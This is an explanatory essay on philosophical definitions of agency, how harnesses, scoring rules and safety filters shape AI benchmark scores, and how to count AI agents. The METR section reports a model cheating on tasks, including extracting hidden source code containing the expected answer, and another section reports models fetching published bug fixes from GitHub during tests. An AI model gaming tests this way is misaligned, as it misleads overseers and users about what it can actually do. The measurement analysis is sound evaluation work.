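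An analyst can do the same with any system that learns, including a person, by adding whatever stores the learning to the list of observables. Someone who could record every connection in a brain might describe a child learning to read as a change of state under fixed physical laws. If reading a program's code is enough to show that the program is not an agent, then reading such a record should be enough to show that the child is not one either. To compare a person and a program fairly, an analyst therefore has to describe both at similar levels.

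The program is adaptable at the level of its moves and results even for a programmer who knows the code, because the programmer can still choose to describe it at that level.

### Moral agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, extended this account to moral agents, which they define as entities that can act for good or evil. They set a threshold on the observables and call an agent morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. Suppose a program controls the heating in a hospital ward and learns from patients' recovery, and the threshold is a minimum temperature of 18 degrees. If the program turns the heating down one night and the ward cools to 15, it is evil by this definition, even if all its earlier actions respected the threshold.

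On this account, a moral agent does not need free will, mental states or responsibility, so animals, organisations and software can all be moral agents.

In *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, Richard Lucas criticises Floridi and Sanders' accounts of morality and agency. He finds difficulties with interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, and with the contrast between agents and patients (the entities that actions affect). In his reading, Floridi and Sanders essentially treat a moral agent as a system viewed at one particular level of abstraction. If he is right, the case for calling a system a moral agent depends mostly on the argument for choosing that level, because another level could give the opposite result.

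Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), distinguish the user's level of abstraction from the designer's. They imagine a table that controls an artificial agent's behaviour, and ask whether the agent can modify none, some or all of it. If the agent can modify none of the table, an observer at the designer's level can tell the agent apart from a human being. They conclude that such an agent is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. They hold that the designer keeps a strong responsibility even when the agent can rewrite the whole table.

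Floridi and Sanders do not claim that artificial moral agents are responsible for what they do, so the two sides disagree less about responsibility than it may seem. They disagree about whether the user's level is enough to make something a moral agent. The designer's level is more useful for deciding who should answer for the cold ward, because it includes the decision to install a program that could turn the heating down that far. The user's level is enough for a nurse who only needs to know whether the program is safe to leave on overnight.

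### A mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

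Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves as it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it moves right and the cheese is there, or if it slips left and the cheese is there instead. The total probability is

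0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Choosing left succeeds 30% of the time. An experimenter can now change the ice or the cheese.

| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Choosing right succeeds | Choosing left succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 55% | 45% |

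The mouse's best choice reverses if the experimenter moves most of the cheese to the left or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way. If the experimenter does both, the best choice stays the same. It also stays the same if the chance of cheese on the right drops from 0.9 to 0.6, so an experimenter who tried only that change would see no adaptation even in a perfectly rational mouse.

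To make this a general test, Kenton and colleagues use two kinds of variable. The mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese take new values in every round. Each has a mechanism variable that specifies how its value is determined. These are, respectively, the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the probable location of the cheese.

To intervene on a mechanism, an experimenter changes it for every round, gives the mouse time to learn, and then checks whether the mouse's decision rule has changed. Pushing the mouse to the left in a single round changes only its position in that round and gives it no chance to adapt.

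Two further checks show what the mouse is adapting for. First, the experimenter gives out cheese with the same probability wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse no longer responds to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Second, the experimenter moves the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. If it then ignores changes in the cheese's location, it had been responding to them because its choice affected where it ended up. The procedure therefore classifies the mouse's choice as a decision and the cheese as its utility, the outcome it values for its own sake.

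Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, the procedure recovers the correct diagram of decisions and utilities. One assumption is that every agent responds optimally to every change of mechanism. Animals often learn slowly or imperfectly, so a mouse that fails the test may be an agent that needed more rounds to learn.

### Thermostats, training and conversations

Suppose someone replaces a room's heater with a cooling device. The thermostat will still switch the device on below 20 degrees, making the room even colder. Because the thermostat does not adapt, it is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But its designers would probably have given it the opposite rule if they had known about the cooling device, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

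The same applies to a program trained by reinforcement learning. Retraining it in a changed environment would produce a different policy, so the training process passes the test. The policy itself generally fails once training has ended and it is frozen. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. An analyst who draws the boundary around only the finished system leaves this process out.

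Deciding whether a frozen policy is an agent is harder when the policy is a language model. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and these usually stay fixed while people use it. But its input includes the earlier part of the conversation. Suppose somebody plays the mouse's game with a model for 100 rounds in one conversation, reports each result, and moves the cheese after round 50. If the model then switches from right to left, it has changed its choices because their effects changed, even though its weights stayed the same.

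An example in *Discovering Agents* suggests that a program can count as an agent even if its code stays the same while it runs. The example is a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among several options and receives a reward each time. Its second choice can depend on the result of the first, and Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies its choice as a decision and its reward as a utility.

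The answer therefore depends on what the analyst calls the policy. If the policy is the rule that maps the whole conversation to the next move, training has fixed it, and the model fails the test. If it is the rule the model follows in the last 20 rounds, given what it learned earlier, the policy has changed and the model may pass. The analyst faced the same choice with the matchbox machine, where the beads played the role that the conversation plays here.

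Kenton and colleagues' second check is especially useful here because a model might simply name whichever side the latest report mentions. The experimenter can tell the model that the mouse will now land on a random square whatever the model chooses. If the model's choices still follow the cheese, that is evidence that it does not choose for the sake of the result, although a player who loses nothing by continuing might also do so out of habit.

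Simple systems can also pass the test. A thermostat with a few extra lines of code could detect that the room gets colder whenever the heater is on and reverse its rule, adapting to the change that made the ordinary thermostat fail. People who want "agent" to imply planning or self-awareness need further tests.

### One program, one agent or two

Many reinforcement learning programs have an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the reward each action will bring. If the critic estimates 0.3 for left and 0.7 for right, the actor goes right. Kenton and colleagues model the actor as trying to choose the action with the highest estimate, and the critic as trying to make the estimate match the actual reward. The critic's utility is minus the square of the error, so if going right brings a reward of 1, the critic's utility is −(1 − 0.7)² = −0.09.

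Suppose the effects of the two actions change. The critic has to revise its estimates, but the actor would act as before if it received the same estimates. The procedure therefore finds two agents with different utilities.

The researcher Paul Christiano had pointed out that another apparently reasonable diagram leads to the wrong conclusion. In that diagram, the critic is the only agent and the actor is part of the machinery. The critic's objective is to make accurate estimates, so the diagram implies that the program is not trying to influence its surroundings or its reward. The program does try to influence them, because the actor chooses the action that the critic estimates will bring the most reward.

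A coarser diagram avoids this mistake by leaving out the critic's estimates and recording only the action, the resulting state and the reward. It shows a single agent that tries to obtain reward. "Two agents" and "one agent" are therefore both accurate descriptions of the system, at different levels of detail. The misleading diagram also has one agent, so the number of agents isn't enough to tell whether a description is right.

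The procedure can also miscount agents. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a person and a robot work towards the same goal, but only the person knows exactly what that goal is. Because the procedure groups decisions by the utilities they serve, it treats the person and the robot as one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error and hope that a later version can separate agents that share a utility.

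Whether a variable counts as a decision also depends on what else is in the model. Kenton and colleagues consider the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings. If all three are in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. If the blueprint is left out, the thermometer becomes the decision. If correctness is left out instead, the blueprint is still the decision, but the thermometer becomes the utility. Each description makes sense, since somebody chose a blueprint to get a thermometer, and a thermometer to get correct readings.

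### Comparing an agent with a device

All these experiments require someone to change what the system's actions do. An astronomer who sees an object moving oddly, or a biologist with only old film of an animal, cannot do that. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a test that needs only a record of behaviour. A device hypothesis describes the system by a rule from inputs to outputs, while an agent hypothesis describes it by a goal and predicts that it will do whatever serves that goal. An analyst assigns each hypothesis a starting probability, then uses Bayes' rule to revise these probabilities in light of the record and see which hypothesis it favours.

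For example, suppose an object starts in the middle of a corridor of 21 squares and makes ten moves to the right, reaching the end. One hypothesis is that the object is an agent heading for one of the other 20 squares, each equally likely to be its goal. Only the last square fits all ten moves, so their probability under this hypothesis is 1/20. A device that moves left or right at random would make the same moves with probability 1/1,024. If the two hypotheses were equally likely at the start, the agent hypothesis is now about 51 times as likely as the random-device hypothesis.

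The result changes if the device always moves in the same direction. There are two such devices, one for each direction, so the probability of the record is 1/2. The device is now ten times as likely as the agent. The object's movements are the same in both calculations, so the conclusion depends on which devices the analyst considers.

A longer record can rule out some devices. If somebody moves the object to different places and it always returns to the same square, a device that always moves right no longer fits. But a device with the rule "move right if you are left of that square, and left if you are right of it" fits perfectly, and describing it takes hardly more words than describing the goal. The same problem arises with the thermostat, because "on below 20, off otherwise" is about as short as "keep the room near 20".

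Kenton and colleagues object that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, describing it by a goal cannot make the description much shorter. Their mouse has just two choices, yet it can still show that it adapts. They also object that a method based only on what a system actually does may mistake an accidental success for agency, as with the rock in the pipe. This second objection is weaker against the Bayesian comparison, because "it stays where it is" is an excellent device hypothesis for a rock. It is stronger when a system's accidental behaviour is complicated.

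In *Formalising the Intentional Stance 1* (2024), McGregor and colleagues take a more general approach, formalising Dennett's practice of treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals. They prove that every system with inputs, outputs and some randomness has at least one interpretation of this kind, though it may be trivial. The simplest trivial interpretation sets the reward to zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

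Requiring the beliefs and goals to determine exactly what the system does would not exclude trivial interpretations. McGregor and colleagues show that the systems with an interpretation meeting this requirement are exactly the deterministic ones. An analyst can always give a deterministic system the goal of doing what it does, which makes every other behaviour worse. No interpretation can make every other behaviour worse for a system that tosses a coin between two actions. If tossing the coin is optimal, both actions must be equally good, so always choosing the first would be optimal too.

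A rock that always stays still therefore meets this requirement, while a mouse that sometimes chooses at random fails it, because the requirement measures predictability instead of agency. To separate the mouse from the rock, the analyst needs a standard for when a goal is worth attributing, such as the shorter description or the adaptation used in the other tests.

### Four properties and a reference frame

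Abel and colleagues argue that every test of agency will depend on choices like these. They begin with four properties, taken largely from a 2009 account by Barandiaran and colleagues. An agent is an individual with a boundary, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. A reference frame consists of four commitments that allow an observer to decide whether a system has these properties:

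- a boundary between the system and its surroundings;
- a set of causal variables, or something similar, for deciding where its actions come from;
- a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful;
- a choice of which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

For the first property, Abel and colleagues note that most agents have many plausible boundaries, and they cite Jiang's finding that quantities such as the optimal policy can change with the boundary. Some readers may think that moving the boundary only picks out a different system and leaves the original unchanged. Abel and colleagues reply that their argument does not rest on this property alone.

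The second property distinguishes a bird that flaps its wings from a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. The energy that brings down the wall comes from the ball and its operator. Abel and colleagues use Kenton and colleagues' work to argue that such judgements depend on which variables are in the causal model, as they did for the thermometer.

Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always outputs a setting of 20 degrees. An observer could say that its goal is to set the temperature to 20, and could also say that a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, the observer needs a further principle, such as Dennett's question of whether it is useful to explain the system by its goals.

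The engineer Lotfi Zadeh argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. For example, a policy that gives one fixed action for each input is adaptive if any change in output counts, because different inputs can produce different actions, but not if only a change in the policy itself counts. Abel and others proved a general version of this result for all policies.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is frame-dependent because each of its components is. This doesn't follow without a further assumption. Suppose a system is the source of its actions only in frames that use one set of variables, and adapts only in frames that use another. Both properties then depend on the frame, but the system never has both at once. It is therefore not an agent in any frame, so whether it is an agent does not depend on the frame.

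The conclusion would follow for any system if an observer could choose each of the four commitments independently, either for or against counting the system as an agent. The observer could choose all four in favour of agency in one frame and reverse one of them in another. But the choices are often linked, since a boundary can divide only the variables that the observer has included, so a proof would have to specify which combinations are allowed. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither a rigorous definition of reference frames nor a formal proof, and present both as the next step.

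It is hard to deny that a system must have a boundary before anyone can call it an agent, but some systems could still be agents in every reasonable frame. People, for example, usually change what they do when they learn that their actions have new consequences, so Kenton and colleagues' test reliably classifies them as agents.

### Relative without being arbitrary

An obvious objection is that frame-dependence makes agency a matter of perspective. If one observer calls a program an agent and another disagrees, each can claim to be right in their own frame, and there seems to be nothing left to investigate. Abel and colleagues invite this objection by repeatedly calling a frame's commitments arbitrary.

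However, a property can be relative without being arbitrary. A passenger sitting in a train may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground and not at all relative to the seat, and both speeds are matters of fact. Similarly, once an observer has specified the mouse, its floor and the time it has to learn, an experiment can show whether moving the cheese changes the mouse's choices.

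Physicists have exact rules for converting a speed in one frame into a speed in another, but nobody has comparable rules for agency. An observer who knows that a program is adaptable at the user's level cannot calculate from this alone whether it is adaptable at the level of its code.

The choice of frame is often less free than the word "arbitrary" suggests, because the observer usually has a question to answer. A homeowner who wants to know what will happen tonight if an electrician has crossed the heater's wires needs a frame that contains the thermostat as it is. The thermostat will not adapt, so the room will become far too cold or too hot. A manufacturer who wants to know what kind of thermostat people will be selling in five years if cooling devices replace heaters needs a frame that includes the designers, who will adapt. If the homeowner used the manufacturer's frame, they would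 wrongly expect the fault to be corrected.

Dennett's standard is this kind of usefulness, which Abel and colleagues suggest researchers could formalise as predictive or explanatory power. They add that it is unclear which principles for selecting a frame are defensible. Prediction alone sometimes can't decide between two descriptions. For example, describing a thermostat as preferring 20 degrees and always choosing well predicts the same behaviour as describing it as preferring extreme temperatures and always choosing badly.

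Prediction also cannot settle every question that people try to answer by calling a system an agent. After the cold night in the hospital ward, the manufacturer may prefer a frame in which the program learned its own behaviour, while the patients' families may prefer one in which the designers failed to limit it. Both frames may predict equally well what the program will do tomorrow. In either frame, the families can correctly point out that the designers could have set a minimum temperature.

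## Measuring an AI model or the product built around it

When a company announces that its AI model scored 80% on a test, the tested system usually included more than the model. A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. To play a game or repair a program, it needs a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and calls it repeatedly. What the score measures depends on which of these parts were inside the boundary of the tested system.

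### What the boundary can include

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, describe a harness as three procedures around a model. If s is the state of the run, including the conversation so far, any files and the remaining budget, then at each step t

cₜ = C(sₜ), aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ), (oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(· | sₜ, aₜ).

C selects the text c given to the model. The model replies with an action a, and π gives the probability of each possible reply. U carries out the action, collects the result o and updates the state. A third procedure, T, determines when the run ends. The model's weights stay the same throughout the run, so the model can use information from an earlier step only if C includes it in the current text.

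Prompts and context management (choosing what to keep from a long conversation) belong to C, tools mostly to U, and limits on time or money to T. A safety filter can block a request before it reaches the model or a reply before it reaches the user. People can also be part of the system, either by approving actions during the run or by writing a strategy into the prompt beforehand.

A network connection can change what a test measures. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested models on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs from public software projects. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. The system in those runs included other programmers' answers, so Liu and Han discarded the results and cut off network access.

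### One model, two scores on the same test

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs tests of general intelligence in AI, published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test called ARC-AGI-3. The test consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. For each level it finishes, the AI scores (h/a)², up to a cap, where h is the number of actions a human baseline player needs and a is the number the AI needs. Taking twice as many actions as the human earns 25%, and ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. A score of 60% therefore does not mean the AI finished 60% of the games.

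ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, that carries forward any notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction to condense the earlier parts of a long conversation.

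The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. The table pairs the scores by setting and gives the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
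| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

Changing the reasoning setting moves the score by as much as 45 points with the Standard harness, but by only about 3 with the Provider Adapter. How much extra reasoning helps Astra on this test therefore depends on the harness. This is probably because Astra has to work out much of the game again at each turn if its earlier reasoning is gone. The costs fit this explanation, as does ARC Prize's finding that the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) where both harnesses solved a game at the same setting. Oddly, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, but ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run, so it is hard to tell whether this would happen again.

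### Why ARC Prize compares models on the lower score

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same interface, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with its own company's context management. It compares companies with the Standard harness because otherwise both the model and the engineering around it would differ between companies. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

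Neither score measures the weights alone. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, announced that official scores would use no harness. But the testers supplied a short prompt and carried each reply over to the next turn, which is a small harness by Wang and colleagues' definition. The paper also concedes that a model might use tools behind the company's programming interface, out of the testers' sight. ARC Prize therefore draws the boundary at that interface, and a company can move features behind it.

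The stricter rule against harnesses built for the test is easier to defend. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tried them on games the researchers had not seen. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize also released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. We learn nothing about the model from that score, just as we learn nothing about a neural network from an alignment map that computes the answer itself.

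OpenAI had objected in July that the official setup was unfair to its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action, and 38.3% in OpenAI's own test with retained reasoning and compaction. Since OpenAI ran the second test, it is worth checking that both used the same games. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that companies can fairly use settings available to all their customers, but not harnesses made for the benchmark. He accepted that settings might then differ between companies, provided that each company reports its settings and the cost.

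OpenAI's objection has some merit, because the same interface can handicap some models more than others. A model that relies on its hidden reasoning may lose a lot when that reasoning disappears, while one that writes good notes loses little. The Standard score is better for comparing companies, but it ranks models only on how they perform when they have to work from notes. A customer who will use OpenAI's context features learns more from the Provider Adapter score.

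The worst mistake is to compare a score from one setup with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% in the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol. ARC Prize's finding that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels also comes from the Provider Adapter, so it does not describe Astra in the Standard harness.

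### How much the harness usually matters

Most of the gaps that Liu and Han found were much smaller than 36 points. They ran seven models in three coding harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent) and also repeated runs. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning with nothing changed. Switching the model changed 26%. Four of the models also attempted a larger set, with 445 tasks that could be scored. In eight of the twelve comparisons on that set between two harnesses running the same model, Liu and Han could rule out a gap of more than 5 points.

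They did find exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two on the larger set. This may be partly because OpenCode does not ask a model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit. Reaching the limit ended 34 attempts, of which 33 failed. Raising it increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, though the increase could be due to chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks but by less than 2 on the larger set.

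Costs can differ between harnesses even when scores do not. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in how many tasks the model solved. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that the harness's effect on token use also depends on the model. Kimi K3 used half as many tokens per solved task in the Pi harness as in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three harnesses tested.

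Other studies found larger effects on scores. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long multilingual tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 92.3% of the time in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. GLM-5.1's success rate varied by less than 1 point across harnesses. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared a simple loop of reasoning and acting with two harnesses that plan first, using questions that require web searches and files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with the best harness than with the worst. That figure leaves out attempts interrupted by a software fault, and counting them as wrong reduces the gap to 14 points. The simple loop also had a different set of tools, so planning may not explain the whole gap. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but on the harder questions Opus, the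 strongest Anthropic model in the study, gained the most from planning.

Wang and colleagues measured the contributions of model and harness together. They ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, and split each average score y into

y = μ + α + β + γ + ε.

Here μ is the overall average, α is the effect of the model and β is the effect of the harness. The interaction, γ, is what a particular pairing of model and harness adds or subtracts beyond those two effects, and ε is the variation between reruns. The model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction for 12% and reruns for 18%.

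Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, seem to have found the opposite. Changing the harness produced 7.8 times as much variance as changing the model in their experiment, compared with 0.18 to 0.64 times as much in Wang and colleagues' four task areas. But Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose three models with similar scores and three harnesses that ranged from one with no error recovery to one with extensive checks. Wang and colleagues used existing harnesses and a more varied group of models. Whether the harness matters more than the model can therefore depend on which harnesses and models are compared.

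Each of the three models that Zhang and colleagues tested came first in one of the three harnesses. The ranking of models, like the optimal policies that Jiang studied, can depend on where the boundary lies. This evidence is weak because the models were within 5 points of each other in every harness. With 100 tasks and two runs each, a repeat of the experiment could change the order.

Wang and colleagues also built a harness whose parts they could switch off one at a time. On browser tasks, removing the summaries of earlier conversation cut Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success rate from 44% to 5%, because the history outgrew the deliberately small space available in 67 of 72 attempts. The ordinary harnesses summarised in only 2% to 5% of attempts, so summarising could not explain much of the difference between them. This helps reconcile the studies. Harnesses tend to score alike when they all provide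 what a task needs, and large gaps appear when one lacks something essential, such as the memory that Astra lost in the Standard harness.

### When success itself has several definitions

Testers can agree on the boundary and still disagree about the score if they record success differently. In June 2026, the research group METR (2026) estimated a 50% time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. A 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that it does not measure how long the model can keep running.

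Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores such attempts.

| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
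|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The rule for scoring cheating can change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model attempts an eight-hour task ten times: it solves the task without cheating four times, cheats three times and fails three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester discards the cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The task is beyond the model's 50% horizon under the first rule but within it under the other two.

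Each rule suits a different question. Someone who wants to delegate work should count cheating as failure, because a program that only appears to pass its tests is useless to them. This rule may underestimate what the model can do, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the attempts avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but it biases the sample if the model cheats mostly on tasks it cannot solve. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets past the tests by any means.

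METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the longest tasks take people about a day, so a horizon of 270 hours extrapolates far beyond anything METR tested. METR instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models. It also thinks that the harness's prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. If testers publish the numbers of honest successes, detected cheating attempts and failures for each task, readers can apply whichever rule fits their question.

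### Safeguards and the EU's two categories

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model succeeds in 40% of attempts at some kind of cyberattack, and that one product's filter stops 95% of these requests while the other's stops none. Testers would measure a success rate of 2% for the first product and 40% for the second. The difference would come from the filter, so testers could not infer from the 2% that the weights lack the skill, or from the 40% that a user of the filtered product could make use of it. The filtered product also would not be safe against a persistent attacker, because 50 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success. A result for one product should hold for the other on tasks the filter doesn't affect, such as adding up a column of figures.

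A tester needs access to a model with and without its safeguards to separate the model's abilities from the safeguards' effect. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably with some of its guardrails removed.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes a similar distinction in law. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many systems. According to the Act's preamble, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

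Under the EU's AI Act, a company that provides a general-purpose model must document it, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the company must also run evaluations that include adversarial tests, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

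The duties for a system depend mostly on what it is for. A program that screens job applicants is high-risk, so once the relevant rules apply, its provider has to manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and ensure adequate accuracy. A chatbot's provider has to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. If an employer's supplier builds the screening program on another company's model, the supplier is responsible for the prompts, tools and filters it adds. It cannot rely only on the model's test scores, because those parts were outside the boundary of the model maker's tests.

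### What a report has to state

Zhang and colleagues propose that every published score come with a "Harness Card" describing the running environment, tools, context, retry rules, logs, checks and permissions. To compare models, they accept either using one harness for all of them or testing every model in several harnesses and reporting how the results vary. Liu and Han would also rerun the test with nothing changed. They estimate that with 45 tasks, even a real difference of 13 points between harnesses would show up only about half the time.

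The table applies these requirements, along with those that follow from the METR and Anthropic cases, to Astra's score of 62.7%.

| What a reader needs to know | Astra's 62.7% |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort |
| Memory between steps | notes that the model chose to keep |
| Tools | none by default, under ARC Prize's policy |
| Human help | no strategies written for the games |
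| Tasks | games from the Semi-Private set, which ARC Prize does not publish |
| Scoring rule | squared efficiency in actions, compared with people |
| Cost | $26,098 |
| Number of runs | one, under ARC Prize's policy |
| Safety filters | not stated |

One entry conflicts with ARC Prize's testing policy, which caps the cost of a run at $10,000. To compare Astra with a model that had to stay under the cap, readers would need to know whether ARC Prize made an exception. The missing entry on safety filters probably matters little for puzzle games, but if it were missing from a test of hacking skills, readers couldn't tell whether a low score came from the model or from its filter.

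## Counting AI agents by weights, conversations, characters and groups

A company that offers an AI model to the public usually runs many copies of it at once. Suppose it runs one set of weights on 50 clusters of machines, with one copy on each. Together they handle 10,000 conversations in a day, and in 500 of these the user asks the model to write both parts of a dialogue. The company has run one set of weights, 50 copies, 10,000 conversations and 10,500 characters. That last figure is correct if the polite assistant in each of the other 9,500 conversations is a separate character, but an analyst could also count it as one character that appeared 9,500 times.

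A running copy is a program on particular machines that uses the model's weights to compute replies. A conversation is one sequence of messages and replies, and a character is whoever the replies seem to come from, such as a helpful assistant or a pirate in a story. A model with tools can also act, for example by editing files. A group is several models, each with tools, that affect one another.

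| Unit | What persists | Inputs | Outputs | Questions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | the numbers, until someone trains them again | training examples and rewards; in use, a text | probabilities for the next piece of text | What did training change? |
| Running copy | a program in the memory of certain machines, until it stops | requests from many users | replies to many users | Which machine failed? |
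| Conversation | the text so far | one user's messages | the replies to them | What can it remember? |
| Character | a pattern of traits and opinions | words addressed to the character | words in its voice | What does it claim to prefer? |
| Model with tools | files, notes and permissions | instructions and results from tools | actions, such as changed files | What did it do, and who permitted it? |
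| Group | shared records, roles and conventions | tasks and results from outside | the joint effects of its members' actions | How did the members divide the work? |

### Weights and running copies

If a developer retrains a model to flatter users less, the change should show up across all its conversations, so a researcher has to sample many of them to check for it. Some preferences also seem to belong to the weights. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, cites Claude models' support for animal welfare but considers such lasting preferences rare.

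An average over conversations may not show what happens within each one. Suppose a researcher starts 1,000 conversations with different openings and asks a model in each which of two tasks it prefers, and it picks the first task in 700. The model may have had a 70% chance of picking the first task in every conversation, or the openings may have determined the answer, with 700 leading to the first task and 300 to the second. The researcher can find out by generating the answer ten times from the same point in one conversation. If the answers vary, the earlier text did not determine the answer in that conversation.

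A contributor to a discussion on pauldfr, a Substack newsletter, thinks that much talk of personas comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs and desires for the whole model. On this view, beliefs belong to individual agents, roughly one per conversation. This fits when the openings of the conversations determine the answer, but a researcher who wants to know why all the conversations changed after retraining still has to consider the weights.

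A running copy is a physical process and the unit a technician can switch off, but it is a poor candidate for what a user talks to. Providers spread requests over many machines, so different copies may write the first and second replies in a conversation, and each copy also serves many other people.

### The conversation as a thread

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers argues that people talk to "quasi-agents" tied to the memory of a conversation. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief, whether or not it has a mind. Chalmers admits that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs, such as a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat. Congdon objects that the simple 1960s chatbot ELIZA would also qualify, although talking to it is very different from talking to a modern model.

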